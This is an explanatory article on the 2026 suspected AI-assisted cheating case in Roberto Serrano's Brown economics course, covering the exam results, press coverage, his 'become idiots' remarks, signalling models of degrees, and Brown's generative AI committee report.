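# Roberto Serrano's "become idiots" remarks and the debate over AI cheating at Brown

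## The course, the two exams and how the story spread

Roberto Serrano is a professor of economics at Brown, an Ivy League university in Providence, Rhode Island. In March 2026 he gave an advanced undergraduate class an unsupervised take-home exam, and the class averaged 96 out of 100. Serrano suspected that many of the students had used generative AI such as ChatGPT. He held the final exam in a classroom, and the average fell to 48.6. In June he went to the press. Gioino's *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (2026), an interview with Serrano in the business magazine Fortune, took its headline from his warning about workers who leave their work to AI. People have since argued about cheating, how to punish it, and whether those who rely on AI stop thinking for themselves.

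### Serrano and his course

Serrano, who was 61 when the story broke, works on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026), an article in the English edition of the Spanish newspaper El País, gives the fullest account of his life. Serrano was born in Madrid and lost his sight at 17 to retinal dystrophy, which he had had since childhood. He learned Braille, studied economics at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid, earned a doctorate at Harvard and then went to Brown, where he has taught for 34 years. An assistant writes on the whiteboard and handles the slides, and he does the rest of the work himself, from class exercises to research papers. He told Pascual that he treats his blindness as one more constraint in an optimisation problem.

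Serrano won the King of Spain Prize for Economics in 2024 and edits for the leading journal in game theory. Gioino notes that Brown's economics department uses a textbook he wrote. Svrluga's Washington Post profile, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* (2026), reports that when Serrano was a student, his father helped him reconstruct the notes he had scrawled in lectures so that he could copy them out in Braille.

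The course in question is ECON 1170, Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory. Welfare economics is the study of how to judge whether one economic outcome is better than another, and social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Both subjects are mathematical, and the exams require proofs. Serrano had taught the course for nearly two decades to small classes of strong students. He told Pascual that enrolment had never passed 30 and had once been as low as eight.

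### The shooting and the take-home midterm

On 13 December 2025 a gunman opened fire in a Brown classroom where students were reviewing for the final exam in Introduction to Economics, killing two students and wounding nine. One of the dead, Ella Cook, had come to Serrano's office that week to ask him to be her adviser, and two of the wounded were his students. The next day Brown cancelled the semester's remaining in-person exams everywhere except the medical school and one executive business programme (Brown University, *Cancelling Fall 2025 In-Person Exams and Extending Grading Deadlines*, 2025).

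The spring semester began a little over a month later. Quite a few students had said they were anxious about being in a classroom, according to *Cheating with AI* (Whitford, 2026), a report for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed. Serrano decided that both the midterm and the final in ECON 1170 would be take-home and closed-book. Students could work wherever they liked, but without notes, books or outside help. He had never given a take-home exam before. He also saw a teaching advantage in the format, because students with practically unlimited time can attempt harder problems.

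Eighty-six students signed up, about three times the usual number. Serrano attributes the increase to the exam format announced in the syllabus, though Svrluga reports only that he wondered whether the format was the cause.

The midterm took place on 5 March. Serrano changed some of the assumptions in models the class had studied and asked students to prove or disprove statements under the new ones, so they could not simply reproduce a proof from the lectures. He had made the exam harder than in earlier years. Forty of the 86 students scored 100. *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, gave the median as 98 out of 100.

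Odd answers also worried the graders. One question had a short direct proof that went straight from the assumptions to the conclusion. When Serrano and his graders put the question to ChatGPT, it produced a proof by contradiction, which supposes that the statement is false and then derives something impossible. Many students had written the same roundabout argument. Serrano called the style "kind of correct, but very off" in the part of Whitford's report reprinted in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026). He also told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams, with points lost on the same questions. The identical exams point to copying between students as well as to AI. The later articles in El País, Fortune and the Washington Post don't mention them.

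AI models can now do mathematics at this level. Svrluga wrote in July 2026 that language models could solve difficult maths problems, something some educators had doubted in 2022. Laurent Lessard, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, told her that AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours.

### The warning and the in-person final

Serrano told the class what he had found and reminded them that they had signed a pledge of academic integrity. He said they responded with silence. He offered to "give the class a chance to prove me wrong" in an email that Ars Technica published and eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (2026) reproduced. The final would now be in person. If its scores had roughly the same distribution as the midterm's, the midterm would count. If they did not, which he said he expected,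 he would void the midterm and give the final more weight.

Fifty-nine students took the three-hour final. Nineteen failed and three scored zero. Serrano said the average on the course's final had never before dropped below 65. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* reports that just two of the 59 came within 10% of their midterm score, and only one of those two did better on the final. The highest mark was a 95, from a student who had also scored 95 on the midterm. Serrano told Svrluga that a very strong group in the class had shown a good command of difficult material.

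He then voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the course grade, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent when a Brown professor made*. The final was originally worth 50%, so the midterm had been worth 30% if the final took over its share.

| | Midterm, 5 March | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Take-home, closed-book, practically unlimited time | In person, three hours |
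| Students who took it | 86 | 59 |
| Average | 96 | 48.6 |
| Highest score | 100 (40 students) | 95 |
| Averages in earlier years | 65 to 80, or 65 to 85 | Never below 65 |
| Share of the course grade, as first planned | Probably 30% | 50% |
| Share of the course grade, in the end | None | 80% |

### Where the reports differ

Readers who compare the coverage will find several numbers that do not match. Most of the mismatches are easy to clear up.

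The most important discrepancy concerns the students who never took the final. Gioino wrote that 27 students dropped the course after Serrano's speech to the class, and Svrluga also reported that 27 dropped it. Pascual says that 27 did not show up. Whitford reported, in the passage carried by Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026), that 18 dropped the class and nine stayed enrolled but did not take the exam. That makes 27 in total, and 86 minus 27 leaves the 59 who took the final. The Inside Higher Ed version is therefore the precise one, and Fortune and the Washington Post counted the nine absentees as dropouts. Of the 27, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm, so the other 18 of the 40 students with perfect scores took the final.

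Pascual's article describes a class of 86 students in one paragraph but 89 students taking the midterm in another. Only 86 fits the other figures, so 89 looks like a mistake.

Serrano has given two ranges for the midterm averages of earlier years. He told The Brown Daily Herald in April that they ran from 65 to 85, but by the summer he was telling Fortune, Inside Higher Ed and others that they ran from 65 to 80. The difference matters little, because an average of 96 is eleven points above the top of even the wider range.

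El País and Fortune give the average on the final as 48, apparently cutting off the decimal from the 48.6 reported by Inside Higher Ed and the Washington Post. The claim in headlines that scores "fell 50%" is close enough, since a fall from 96 to 48.6 is 47.4 points, or just under half. But the midterm average covers all 86 students, while the final average covers only the 59 who stayed. This difference explains little of the drop, because even if all 27 missing students had scored 100 on the midterm, the other 59 would still have averaged about 94 on it.

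Nearly all of these figures come from Serrano. Duke Kunshan University's newsletter *AI × LEARNING* (2026) redrew them as a chart and credits the data to him via Inside Higher Ed. In the statements that Gioino and Svrluga printed, Brown's spokesman neither confirmed nor disputed the figures.

### From the student paper to the national press

The Brown Daily Herald reported the story first, in April, before the final exam. Its article treated ECON 1170 as one of several cases in the economics department, where other teachers had noticed near-perfect homework but weak exam results. Serrano had already decided to return to in-person exams in all his courses, and a colleague, Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, said he too would stop giving take-home exams for the foreseeable future. The article is mostly about how to set exams and describes no clash between Serrano and the administration.

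That clash came with the El País article of 28 June. By then Serrano had the results of the final and was unhappy with how Brown's leaders had received his complaint. Pascual reported that at least 50 students had cheated, and called the case the biggest known scandal at Brown and in the Ivy League. The claim about the Ivy League is doubtful, because Harvard investigated about 125 students in 2012 over a take-home final in a government course. That case did not involve AI. The next day in Fortune, Gioino credited El País but narrowed the claim to the largest known AI-assisted cheating scandal in the Ivy League, which is easier to defend.

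Blogs and local media covered the story within days. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the opening of the El País article in *AI cheating on math econ at Brown* (2026). The Rhode Island news site GoLocalProv interviewed Serrano, and Legal Insurrection's *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI in His* (2026) published extracts in which he said that the university's reaction disappointed him more than the cheating.

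Whitford's report for Inside Higher Ed, published on 8 July, included a chart showing the midterm and final scores of each of the 59 students who took both exams. Earlier articles had given only the two class averages. Nearly all the midterm scores were between 85 and 100. The final scores ranged far lower, and three students who had scored 100 on the midterm scored zero on the final. The report also quoted Serrano's second version of the Fortune remark, "We cannot choose to become idiots."

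The chart spread quickly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan posted about it the same day and praised students 1, 22 and 31, whose marks had held up. He pointed out that 27 people had left before the final and concluded that "the reality is even worse", which is a guess, since those students have no final scores. FlowingData, a data visualisation site, reposted the chart with a joke exempting student number one from its advice that students learn to think for themselves.

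By 10 July, Nate Anderson had written about the case for the technology site Ars Technica, and readers were arguing about it on the discussion site Slashdot. On 13 July, Fox News published *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass AI* (2026), a headline that emphasized Brown's conduct over the students'. Svrluga's mid-July article for the Washington Post discussed the class alongside other universities' responses to AI. Princeton, for example, had begun to require supervisors in exam rooms. Serrano told her that hundreds of people from all kinds of schools had written to him, most with the same worry about AI in their own classrooms.

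## What Serrano said, and the argument behind it

### Two remarks about idiots

The sentence that gave Fortune its headline is about workers, and it begins with "if". Serrano had been talking about what mediocre graduates would do to Brown's reputation when he turned to work in general. "If workers are just going to press a button" and have an AI agent do the job, he told Gioino, "that's inscribing a world in which humanity has chosen to become idiots." He added: "We stop thinking." ("Inscribing" may be a mishearing of "describing", which fits the sentence better.)

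The headline kept only the last six words of the main sentence. Without the condition, Serrano's warning about a possible future sounds like a claim about the present. Because the rest of the headline is about cheating at Brown, readers will probably assume the idiots are his students, but he did not call them that in the interview.

The other wording in the press, "We cannot choose to become idiots", comes from Whitford's report for Inside Higher Ed nine days later, where the subject is cheating. In the passage as reprinted in The Next Web's *We cannot choose to become idiots*, Serrano says that society cannot let "a significant fraction of our best young minds think that cheating is okay", because this leads to a declining and then a failed society. The remark about idiots follows directly. But Calcalist's *AI cheating scandal at Brown University exposes challenge facing higher education*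 and Tom's Hardware both print an ellipsis before it, so some words are probably missing, and Serrano may have linked cheating to idiocy less closely than The Next Web's version suggests.

Serrano makes a different claim in each remark. The Fortune remark is about what AI use does to people's thinking, so it applies even to a worker who lets an AI agent do the job with the boss's approval and isn't cheating anyone. The Inside Higher Ed remark is about what happens to a society that tolerates dishonesty.

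### What he told the class

Serrano was blunter with his students. According to Gioino, Serrano returned to class after grading the midterm and said that anyone who had just pressed a button was "completely irrelevant". He asked why they were at a university "if you refuse to learn", and whether they thought they needed a Brown degree to press a button. He said of the pledge they had signed, "Sadly, that's the value of your signature." He suspected that most of the cheaters weren't in the room.

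According to Svrluga, Serrano asked "Why are you here?" after the final, when he told the class that he was voiding the midterm. He may have asked it twice.

The key word in Serrano's speech is "irrelevant." He accused the cheaters of dishonesty, but also of making themselves useless, since anyone can pass on a machine's answer. His wider argument starts from the second accusation.

### From one exam to a declining society

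Serrano did not set out the whole argument in any one interview. Put together, his remarks run like this:

1. A student who only passes on AI output adds nothing to it.
2. A degree is useful to employers only as long as it tells them something about the holder's ability.
3. If a university tolerates cheating, its degree tells employers less, and all its graduates lose by it, including the honest ones.
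4. A society whose ablest young people accept cheating will decline.

The claim about degrees was a reply to a New York Times essay about Stanford, almost certainly Baker's *What A.I. Did to My College Class* (2026). Theo Baker, then a Stanford senior, described a freshman at a yacht party paid for by venture capitalists who, with ChatGPT still open in the next window, signed a declaration that he had not used it. Baker wrote that education can come second to future success, which people often define as a windfall. The Decoder's *A Stanford student reflects on his ChatGPT class* summarises the incentives he described: a Stanford computer science degree no longer guarantees a first job, because junior programmers now compete with language models, while some classmates have grown rich from AI start-ups. Students who see this start to treat education as an afterthought.

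Serrano called this way of thinking "very naive". He told Gioino that the Brown label would keep its value "for a while", but that the market would find out sooner or later if Brown kept producing mediocre students who refused to learn. He disagrees with the students in the essay more than with Baker, who also criticizes them.

He also told the Chronicle of Higher Education that years from now his students' grades won't matter but what they learned will (reprinted in The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating*). This seems to clash with his worry about the Brown label, unless a degree mostly helps people get their first job and skill matters more after that.

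### What a degree tells an employer

The argument about the Brown label is an example of what economists call signalling, which means showing a hidden quality through something that is hard to fake. Michael Spence published the classic model in 1973, and *Only Time Will Tell* (2020) restates it. In the model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but abler workers produce more and need less effort to get an education. A degree can then reveal ability even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as weaker students find it not worth the effort.

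AI could break this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a degree is worth 50 to either student, and the effort of earning it, on the same scale, is 30 for an able student and 70 for a weak one. Only the able student takes the degree, so employers can tell the two apart. Now suppose AI reduces the effort to 10 for both. Both students take the degree, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

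In practice some students cheat and others don't, so the degree loses information gradually. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a graduate with the skill is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and one without it is worth $40,000. The employer can't tell them apart, so it pays every graduate what the average graduate is worth.

| Invented example | 10% of holders lack the skill | 60% of holders lack the skill |
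|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given holder has the skill | 90% | 40% |
| What the employer pays each holder | $94,000 | $64,000 |
| Skilled graduate's pay, compared with true worth | $6,000 too little | $36,000 too little |
| Unskilled graduate's pay, compared with true worth | $54,000 too much | $24,000 too much |

The honest graduate is equally skilled in both columns but earns $30,000 less in the right-hand one because classmates cheated. This is the harm Serrano has in mind. Cheating also pays less as it spreads, because cheaters rely on a reputation that other people earned.

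How much an employer can still learn from the degree depends on the other applicants. If 40% of applicants without the degree also have the skill, then in the 60% case the degree gives the employer no information about who has it.

The 60% figure is close to Serrano's estimate that at least 50 of his 86 students cheated. But that estimate covers one midterm in one course, and a student who cheats on a midterm can still learn the material later. Nobody has shown that 60% of Brown graduates lack the skills their degrees imply.

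It makes sense for each student to cheat, as long as nobody catches them, even though cheating damages something they all share and they would all be better off if nobody cheated. Suppose one of 1,000 graduates cheats instead of learning, and the average value of a graduate falls by $60 as a result. The cheater saves months of work and loses $60 like everyone else, while the group as a whole loses $60,000.

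Formal work on AI and signalling supports a similar conclusion. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. It treats education as the case where the submitted work has no market value in itself. As long as employers can still tell stronger workers from weaker ones, no worker gains from access to AI, and many are worse off.

There is some evidence from a real market too, though it concerns job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, a large online freelance market. Before language models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers in the simulation hired workers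 from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. A degree contains much more information than a cover letter, so the effect of cheating on degrees could be much smaller.

### How quickly would employers notice?

Serrano gave no date for his prediction, which makes it hard to test. "For a while" and "sooner or later" could mean one hiring season or a generation.

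Economists disagree about how fast employers see through a misleading credential. *Assessments in Education* (2022), a review of research on grading, describes studies in which higher grades won applicants more interviews. In one case, a sign of strong maths skills on a CV brought more replies from employers but had no visible effect on later earnings. The review takes this to mean that employers screen by grades at first and then quickly learn what their workers can do. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, thinks they are much slower. He argues that even when employers realise they have a bad worker, they often wait a long time to act and then help pass the worker on to another firm, so misleading credentials continue to pay off. Caplan attributes about 80% of the financial return to schooling to signalling, according to Econlib's *Schooling Is Mostly Signaling*.

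Even an employer who quickly spots a weak Brown graduate learns mainly about that graduate. To value a Brown degree less, employers would need to see many such graduates and notice that earlier ones were better. The degree's value also reflects how hard it is to get into Brown. The university admits about 5.5% of applicants, according to Calcalist, and cheating in college courses does not change what admission indicates about a student.

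The hiring figures in Saunders's *Why Employers No Longer Trust College Degrees* complicate the prediction further. Saunders, who teaches at a public university, uses the Brown case as an example of a signal becoming unreliable. He reports that the share of employers who screen applicants by grade average fell from about 73% to the low 40s over roughly a decade, with most of the fall coming before the current alarm over AI. He also reports that 81% of employers now use some kind of skills test, up from 56% in 2022. These figures fit Serrano's view that employers eventually stop believing a weak signal. But the share of firms that recruit from a short list of elite universities also rose, from 17% in 2022 to 26%. If employers distrust grades in general, they may rely more on a university's reputation. Brown could then be one of the last universities to suffer from cheating, and graduates of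 less famous universities would suffer first.

Part of the harm to them would come from extra tests. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), engineering students in India said that others used AI to cheat in placement tests, which employers use to screen applicants. One described job interviews as "a lot harder than what the actual job might be". The numbers from the example above show why an employer might make hiring that hard. Suppose 90% of skilled applicants pass a firm's test and 20% of unskilled ones do. When 10% of degree holders lack the skill, about 98% of those who pass have it. When 60% lack it, only 75% of those who pass have it, and the firm has a reason to set a harder test.

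Some writers think the discounting of degrees has already begun. Hendrick, in *The Death of the University Degree*, points to Britain, where 946,000 people aged 16 to 24 are not in education, employment or training. This evidence is weak because he counts only "thousands" of graduates among them, and young people can be out of work for many other reasons.

It isn't clear that grades have lost much of their meaning so far. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses that rely heavily on work AI can do with courses that don't, and found no robust divergence in their grades after ChatGPT came out. But Saunders cites a Berkeley working paper that found A grades surged at public universities in the courses most exposed to AI. Even steady grades wouldn't prove that grades have kept their meaning, because teachers who grade on a curve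 can give out the same number of As while students learn less.

### If AI does the job anyway

A more basic objection is that employers may not care whether a graduate can write a proof without AI. In *AI and Exams*, an economist's response to the case, Friedman compares testing students without AI, if they will have it at work, to judging basketball players with one hand tied behind their backs. Friedman suggests that employers want to know about the skills AI cannot replace, and that it was up to Serrano to find ways to test them.

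He also answers his own objection by suggesting that an exam may matter less as a test of what a student has learned than as a test of how well the student can learn. Different jobs need different skills, but nearly all need people who can pick up new ones. On this view, a welfare economics proof is worth testing even if no employer will ask for one. A reader of Friedman's post added that someone who doesn't understand the basics can't instruct the AI properly or judge its output.

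Whether Serrano's argument holds depends on how AI changes the gap in value between graduates who have the skill and those who don't. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI raises the unskilled graduate's value from $40,000 to $90,000 and leaves the skilled graduate's at $100,000. Even when 60% of degree holders lack the skill, the average holder is worth $94,000, so the honest graduate loses only $6,000 and cheating does little harm. Serrano would be right that the degree was losing value, but it would be worth little because anyone with the same AI could do nearly the same work, not because students cheated.

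If skilled people get more out of AI than unskilled people do, the gap between them widens and cheating costs honest graduates more than before. Suppose AI makes the skilled graduate worth $200,000 and the unskilled one $90,000. In the 60% case, the average is $134,000, and the honest graduate loses $66,000.

Serrano's point about the button holds in either case, because a graduate who only relays AI output is worth no more than the AI, which an employer can buy directly. He also values effort for reasons unrelated to employers. He told Svrluga that losing his sight taught him that "learning and succeeding doesn't come without effort". Serrano thinks people learn through effort, so cheaters harm themselves even if no employer finds out, whereas in Spence's model effort can be useless except for revealing ability.

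### His supporters, and where he stops

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, agrees with Serrano that a failed society starts with the failure of its most promising young people. He calls the midterm a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it. The resource was the professor's trust. Each student could profit from abusing it, but once everyone did, professors would stop trusting any of them. He disagrees with Serrano that the students will become idiots, because he thinks most of them already are, since they were too dim to see this dilemma.

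That last part doesn't follow, because a student can fully understand a tragedy of the commons and still gain by cheating, as the $60 example shows.

Alberto's better argument is that AI has changed the scale of cheating. Cheating used to take time and nerve, which kept it rare enough for universities to handle one student at a time. Now a student can paste a whole problem into a chatbot and have an answer in seconds. A reprimand is enough when one student cheats, but the university has to change how it works when the whole class does. He wants oral exams, and he raises the idea of expelling students for life for a first offence and revoking degrees retroactively. He would have universities fully embrace AI where it teaches students but ban it completely where it lets them skip the learning.

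Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True, supports Serrano on moral grounds. He argues that teachers who say they can't blame students for taking an easy chance to cheat are telling them that cheating is fine as long as they get away with it.

None of them offers much evidence for the last step, from cheating students to a declining society. Baker's essay comes closest, describing students who spent dormitory funds on their friends and lied about having Covid to get food delivery credits. But he also writes that Stanford's reputation for integrity was already shaky when he arrived, before ChatGPT existed. Dishonesty elsewhere may have led to cheating with AI as much as the other way round.

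Serrano's own position is milder than the headline suggests. He told Gioino that he was sure AI had appropriate uses and could be very useful to students, and he made a point of praising the strong group in his class. He asks for guardrails, with consequences if they fail. He also wants an open debate about how large the problem is, which is partly why the quiet response of Brown's leaders frustrated him. He was fairly lenient with the class, too. Calcalist reports that he lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40. The 19 students who failed scored below 40.

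## The replies that blame the exam, the pressure on students or the ban on AI

Serrano blames the students who cheated and wants them to face consequences. Many people who followed the story put at least part of the blame elsewhere. Some thought his exam invited cheating, some pointed to the pressure on students, and some thought AI should not have been banned from the exam at all.

### An exam that invited cheating

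The complaint about take-home exams is older than ChatGPT. In 2012, Harvard had a case over students who had worked together on a take-home final. Margaret Soltan, an English professor who blogs about universities, didn't consider it news. In *ud SO can’t get excited about this* (Soltan, 2012), she called online and take-home exams "invitations to cheat" and wrote that professors shouldn't set them unless they don't care how some students will complete them.

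The biologist PZ Myers learned the same lesson during the pandemic, when he had to give his exams online. In *No! You’re saying students cheat?* (2026), a post on his blog Pharyngula, he recalls that scores shot up and he knew at once why. He didn't punish anyone, because he "couldn't blame them for taking advantage of the system". As soon as he could, he moved all his exams back into the classroom. He kept weekly online quizzes worth less than 10% of the grade, and tells students to cheat on them freely and work through them together. The quiz scores are inflated, but he doesn't mind because students who work together teach each other.

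Myers also criticizes Serrano's offer to his class to count the midterm if the final scores were about the same. He calls it a "phony deal" because Serrano should have known that scores would fall. Past results support this criticism. No earlier class had averaged more than 85 on the midterm, so these students would have had to outdo all of them to come near 96 on a three-hour exam. Even an honest class would probably have fallen short. But Myers is wrong to suppose that the exam consisted largely of essay questions, which students could fill with AI text, because it asked for proofs.

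Brown's own rules give the critics some support. The academic code urges faculty to avoid procedures that make it easy to get unauthorised help, according to Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). A closed-book exam that students take alone, with a laptop nearby and practically unlimited time, is hard to reconcile with that advice. The report also cites surveys from 2002 to 2010 in which 90% of undergraduates considered using crib notes serious or moderate cheating, but only 60% said the same about pasting text from the internet. The committee infers that many students have never considered it "really" cheating to use technology outside a supervised room.

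Serrano now agrees about the format. He told Gioino that take-home exams make it "too easy for students to succumb to temptation", and he no longer counts weekly homework towards the grade.

Jerry Coyne had Myers in mind when he complained of teachers who in effect tell students that cheating is fine if they get away with it. Coyne writes on Why Evolution Is True that most people with a sense of right and wrong would find cheating unethical, however tempting. The two biologists disagree less than this suggests. Coyne also wants to end take-home exams, and Myers moved his own exams back into the classroom, which he probably would not have done if he had thought the cheating harmless.

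They still disagree about blame, and in the Brown case Coyne has the better argument. Serrano may have made a mistake, but his students made a worse one. "Taking advantage of the system" describes a student who finds a loophole, but Serrano's students knew that the exam was closed-book and had signed a pledge. The old surveys are not much of a defense either, because 95% of those undergraduates counted using an electronic device during an exam as cheating, and a take-home exam is still an exam. Under Brown's code, teachers should avoid making cheating easy, but students who take credit for work that isn't their own are still dishonest.

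He also had a reason for the mistake, and Myers doesn't say what else he should have offered students who were afraid of classrooms.

### Why each student might cheat

Laurent Lessard, the Northeastern engineering professor, described the problem to Svrluga in terms of incentives rather than blame. Students know that AI could get them a better grade and that they will compete for jobs and admissions with classmates who use it.

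Serrano's field has a standard way to model this. Suppose two equally able students, Ana and Ben, take an exam graded on a curve, so the higher score gets an A and the lower score a B. In this invented example, an A is worth 10 points to each of them and a B is worth 4. If both are honest, or both cheat, each has an even chance of the A, so each student's grade is worth 7 points on average. If only one cheats, the cheater is certain to get the A. A cheater also loses 2 points, for the lost learning and the risk of punishment, minus the value of the hours saved.

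| Invented payoffs | Ben is honest | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | Ana 7, Ben 7 | Ana 4, Ben 8 |
| Ana cheats | Ana 8, Ben 4 | Ana 5, Ben 5 |

If Ben is honest, Ana gets 8 points by cheating and 7 by staying honest. If Ben cheats, she gets 5 by cheating and 4 by staying honest. She therefore cheats whatever she expects Ben to do, and Ben reasons the same way. Neither gains on the other in the ranking, and each gets 5 points instead of the 7 they would have had if both had stayed honest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

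Whether Ana cheats depends on how much she expects to lose by it. Whatever Ben does, cheating raises her chance of the A by 50 percentage points, and because the grades are six points apart, that gains her 3 points on average. She cheats as long as her expected loss is below 3. A bad conscience could increase that loss, and so could a penalty, which is the simplest argument for consequences. If Ana would count a punishment as a loss of 20 points, an extra 5% chance of receiving it adds one point to her expected loss, and any larger increase makes honesty the better choice.

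When a class is graded on a curve, cheating also hurts honest students. Irene Zheng, who studies applied mathematics and economics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that many economics classes give an A to 30% or 40% of students, and that this makes cheating more likely. In Serrano's class, the student who came top in the final ranked no higher than 41st out of 86 on the midterm, behind the forty with perfect scores. If Serrano had given As to the top 40% on the midterm, only 34 students would have received one, and that student would not have been among them.

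Zheng was talking about economics classes in general, and nobody has established that Serrano graded ECON 1170 on a curve. Serrano's fixed pass mark suggests that he didn't, at least to decide who failed.

Now suppose there is no curve. Anyone who reaches a set score gets an A, and an honest student has an even chance of reaching it. Honesty is then worth 7 points and cheating 8, whatever the other student does. Ana and Ben still cheat, but now they end up with 8 points each. Neither has harmed the other's grade, and neither can say that the other left them no choice. The loss falls on the employers who rely on the degree and the graduates who earned it honestly. In this example, the curve changes who bears the loss but doesn't make cheating more tempting, because Ana gains one point from cheating either way.

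Lessard's argument implies that some rivalry remains in a course without a curve, because students still compete with each other after graduation. A reader of Coyne's blog wanted to ban student use of AI from high school through college, partly out of fear that students who would rather not use it feel forced to keep up with those who do.

A student's gain from cheating also depends on preparation. In the version without a curve, a student with a 90% chance of earning an A honestly would gain only 0.6 points from cheating, before the downsides are subtracted, and so stays honest. A student with a 10% chance would gain 5.4 points.

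Friedman suggests using hard-to-police tests only to show students and teachers what the class has learned, and basing grades on work that is supervised or seriously checked for cheating. He argues that nobody has a reason to cheat on a test that doesn't count. That may be too hopeful, since Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that she sees signs of AI even in homework she grades for effort. Some students mainly want to save time, which can matter more to them than learning the material.

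### Students under pressure

Brown's staff tend to describe students who cheat as desperate. Love Wallace, the associate dean who reviews every allegation under the academic code, told The Brown Daily Herald that violators generally make "a split second decision" while trying to cope with immense pressure, and almost never act out of malice. Kuo said students in these cases usually haven't studied and are "panicking like crazy".

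The students the paper interviewed gave more varied reasons. Liam Fitzgerald, who studies business economics, thought many people cheat because they have a lot going on and don't believe they can learn the material in the time they give it. Genie Dickens, who studies biology and economics, blamed practice exams, which show students what will be on the test, so some store the formulas in a calculator or write them on a note.

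Students at Brown were under unusually heavy pressure that spring. Gioino reports that the two students of Serrano's who survived the shooting had fought for their lives for weeks. A student who couldn't face an exam in a classroom had an honest reason to choose ECON 1170, so the jump in enrolment doesn't by itself show that people signed up to cheat.

But panic is a poor explanation for cheating on an exam with practically no time limit. Serrano's students could take a break and come back to the problem. Anyone who asked ChatGPT a question then had to write up the proof and decide to hand it in, with plenty of time to reconsider. Impulse is an even weaker explanation for the identical exams that Serrano says he received from study partners, because people working at home have to arrange to share answers. Dickens's explanation doesn't fit well either, since a note full of formulas is of little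 use when the exam asks for proofs under assumptions the class has never seen.

Fitzgerald's explanation is more convincing. Extra hours do little for students who haven't learned enough to start the problem, and those students have access to AI the whole time. They are under real pressure, but it comes from weeks of work they didn't do, which is a weaker excuse than panic.

The cases Wallace and Kuo described may also be unrepresentative, because they were cases that reach the academic code process, and students who panic may be easier to catch. Suppose that 20 out of 100 cheaters panic and 80 plan ahead. If the university catches half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second, the dean meets ten students who panicked and four who planned. The dean would reasonably conclude that most cheaters panic, although only a fifth do.

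The students of ECON 1170 could say which description fits, but the main coverage doesn't include their accounts. The Brown Daily Herald doesn't say that Zheng, Fitzgerald or Dickens took the course, and neither Gioino nor Svrluga quotes anyone who did. The only reaction reported is Serrano's own account that students were silent after his speech. Students have good reason to stay quiet, since anyone who explained publicly why they cheated would be admitting to a violation.

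### Teaching with AI instead of banning it

Others think the exam tested the wrong thing. Friedman compares AI to the calculator. He writes that it makes no sense to allow calculators in an arithmetic test, but that arithmetic by hand may no longer be worth testing if everyone who does arithmetic has a calculator. A reader of Coyne's blog remembered a 1974 chemistry course that allowed only slide rules, and by the next semester students could use calculators. Another reader called banning AI a non-starter, because many jobs now require people to work with language models.

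One of Friedman's readers replied that someone who can't do arithmetic by hand at all doesn't understand it, and so can't go on to more advanced mathematics. The calculator comparison is also a poor fit for a closed-book exam, which is meant to test what students can prove by themselves.

Brown University's own committee on generative AI in teaching and learning made the fullest case for bringing AI into courses in its report, published on 7 July, nine days after the El País article. The provost, Francis Doyle, had appointed the committee in March 2025. One of its two chairs was Michael Littman, a computer scientist who became the university's first associate provost for AI in July 2025 (Brown University, 2026). The 13 members were faculty and staff, and included no students or economists. Doyle instructed them to ask how Brown could best use generative AI and explicitly set aside whether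 it should, so the committee was unlikely to recommend a general ban.

The committee's members closely read about 60 publications and compared the policies of 12 other universities. Three master's students used an AI model to sort almost 3,000 Brown syllabuses from two academic years. The committee also posted an online feedback form in October 2025, and 697 people filled it in.

| Share who reported each concern | Undergraduates (147) | Graduate and medical students (276) | Faculty (105) |
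|---|---|---|---|
| Less long-term learning | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| Harm to users' cognitive capacity | 87% | 79% | 80% |
| Student cheating | 74% | 61% | 75% |

The committee warns against treating the respondents as representative, since people with strong views were more likely to respond. The warning seems justified, because 81% of the faculty who responded said they had a course policy on AI, but only 34% of the syllabuses from 2024–25 contained one. Some of the other courses may have added a policy by the following autumn.

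Subject to that caution, the undergraduates who responded were about as worried about cheating as their professors. They were also divided over bans on AI, which 21 named as the most helpful course policy and 11 as the most unhelpful. Among graduate and medical students, 17 named a ban as the most helpful and 19 as the most unhelpful. Some of the students who want a ban may, like Ana, be happy to stay honest if they could count on their classmates to do the same.

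Among professors who never use AI, 95% said they forbid it in at least some of their courses, compared with 8% of those who use it daily. Only 23% of the faculty said they ask students to use AI, most often to criticise what it produces. In one medical course, for example, students ask Google's Gemini to write a diagnostic report, which they then critique using the symptoms they have observed in the patient.

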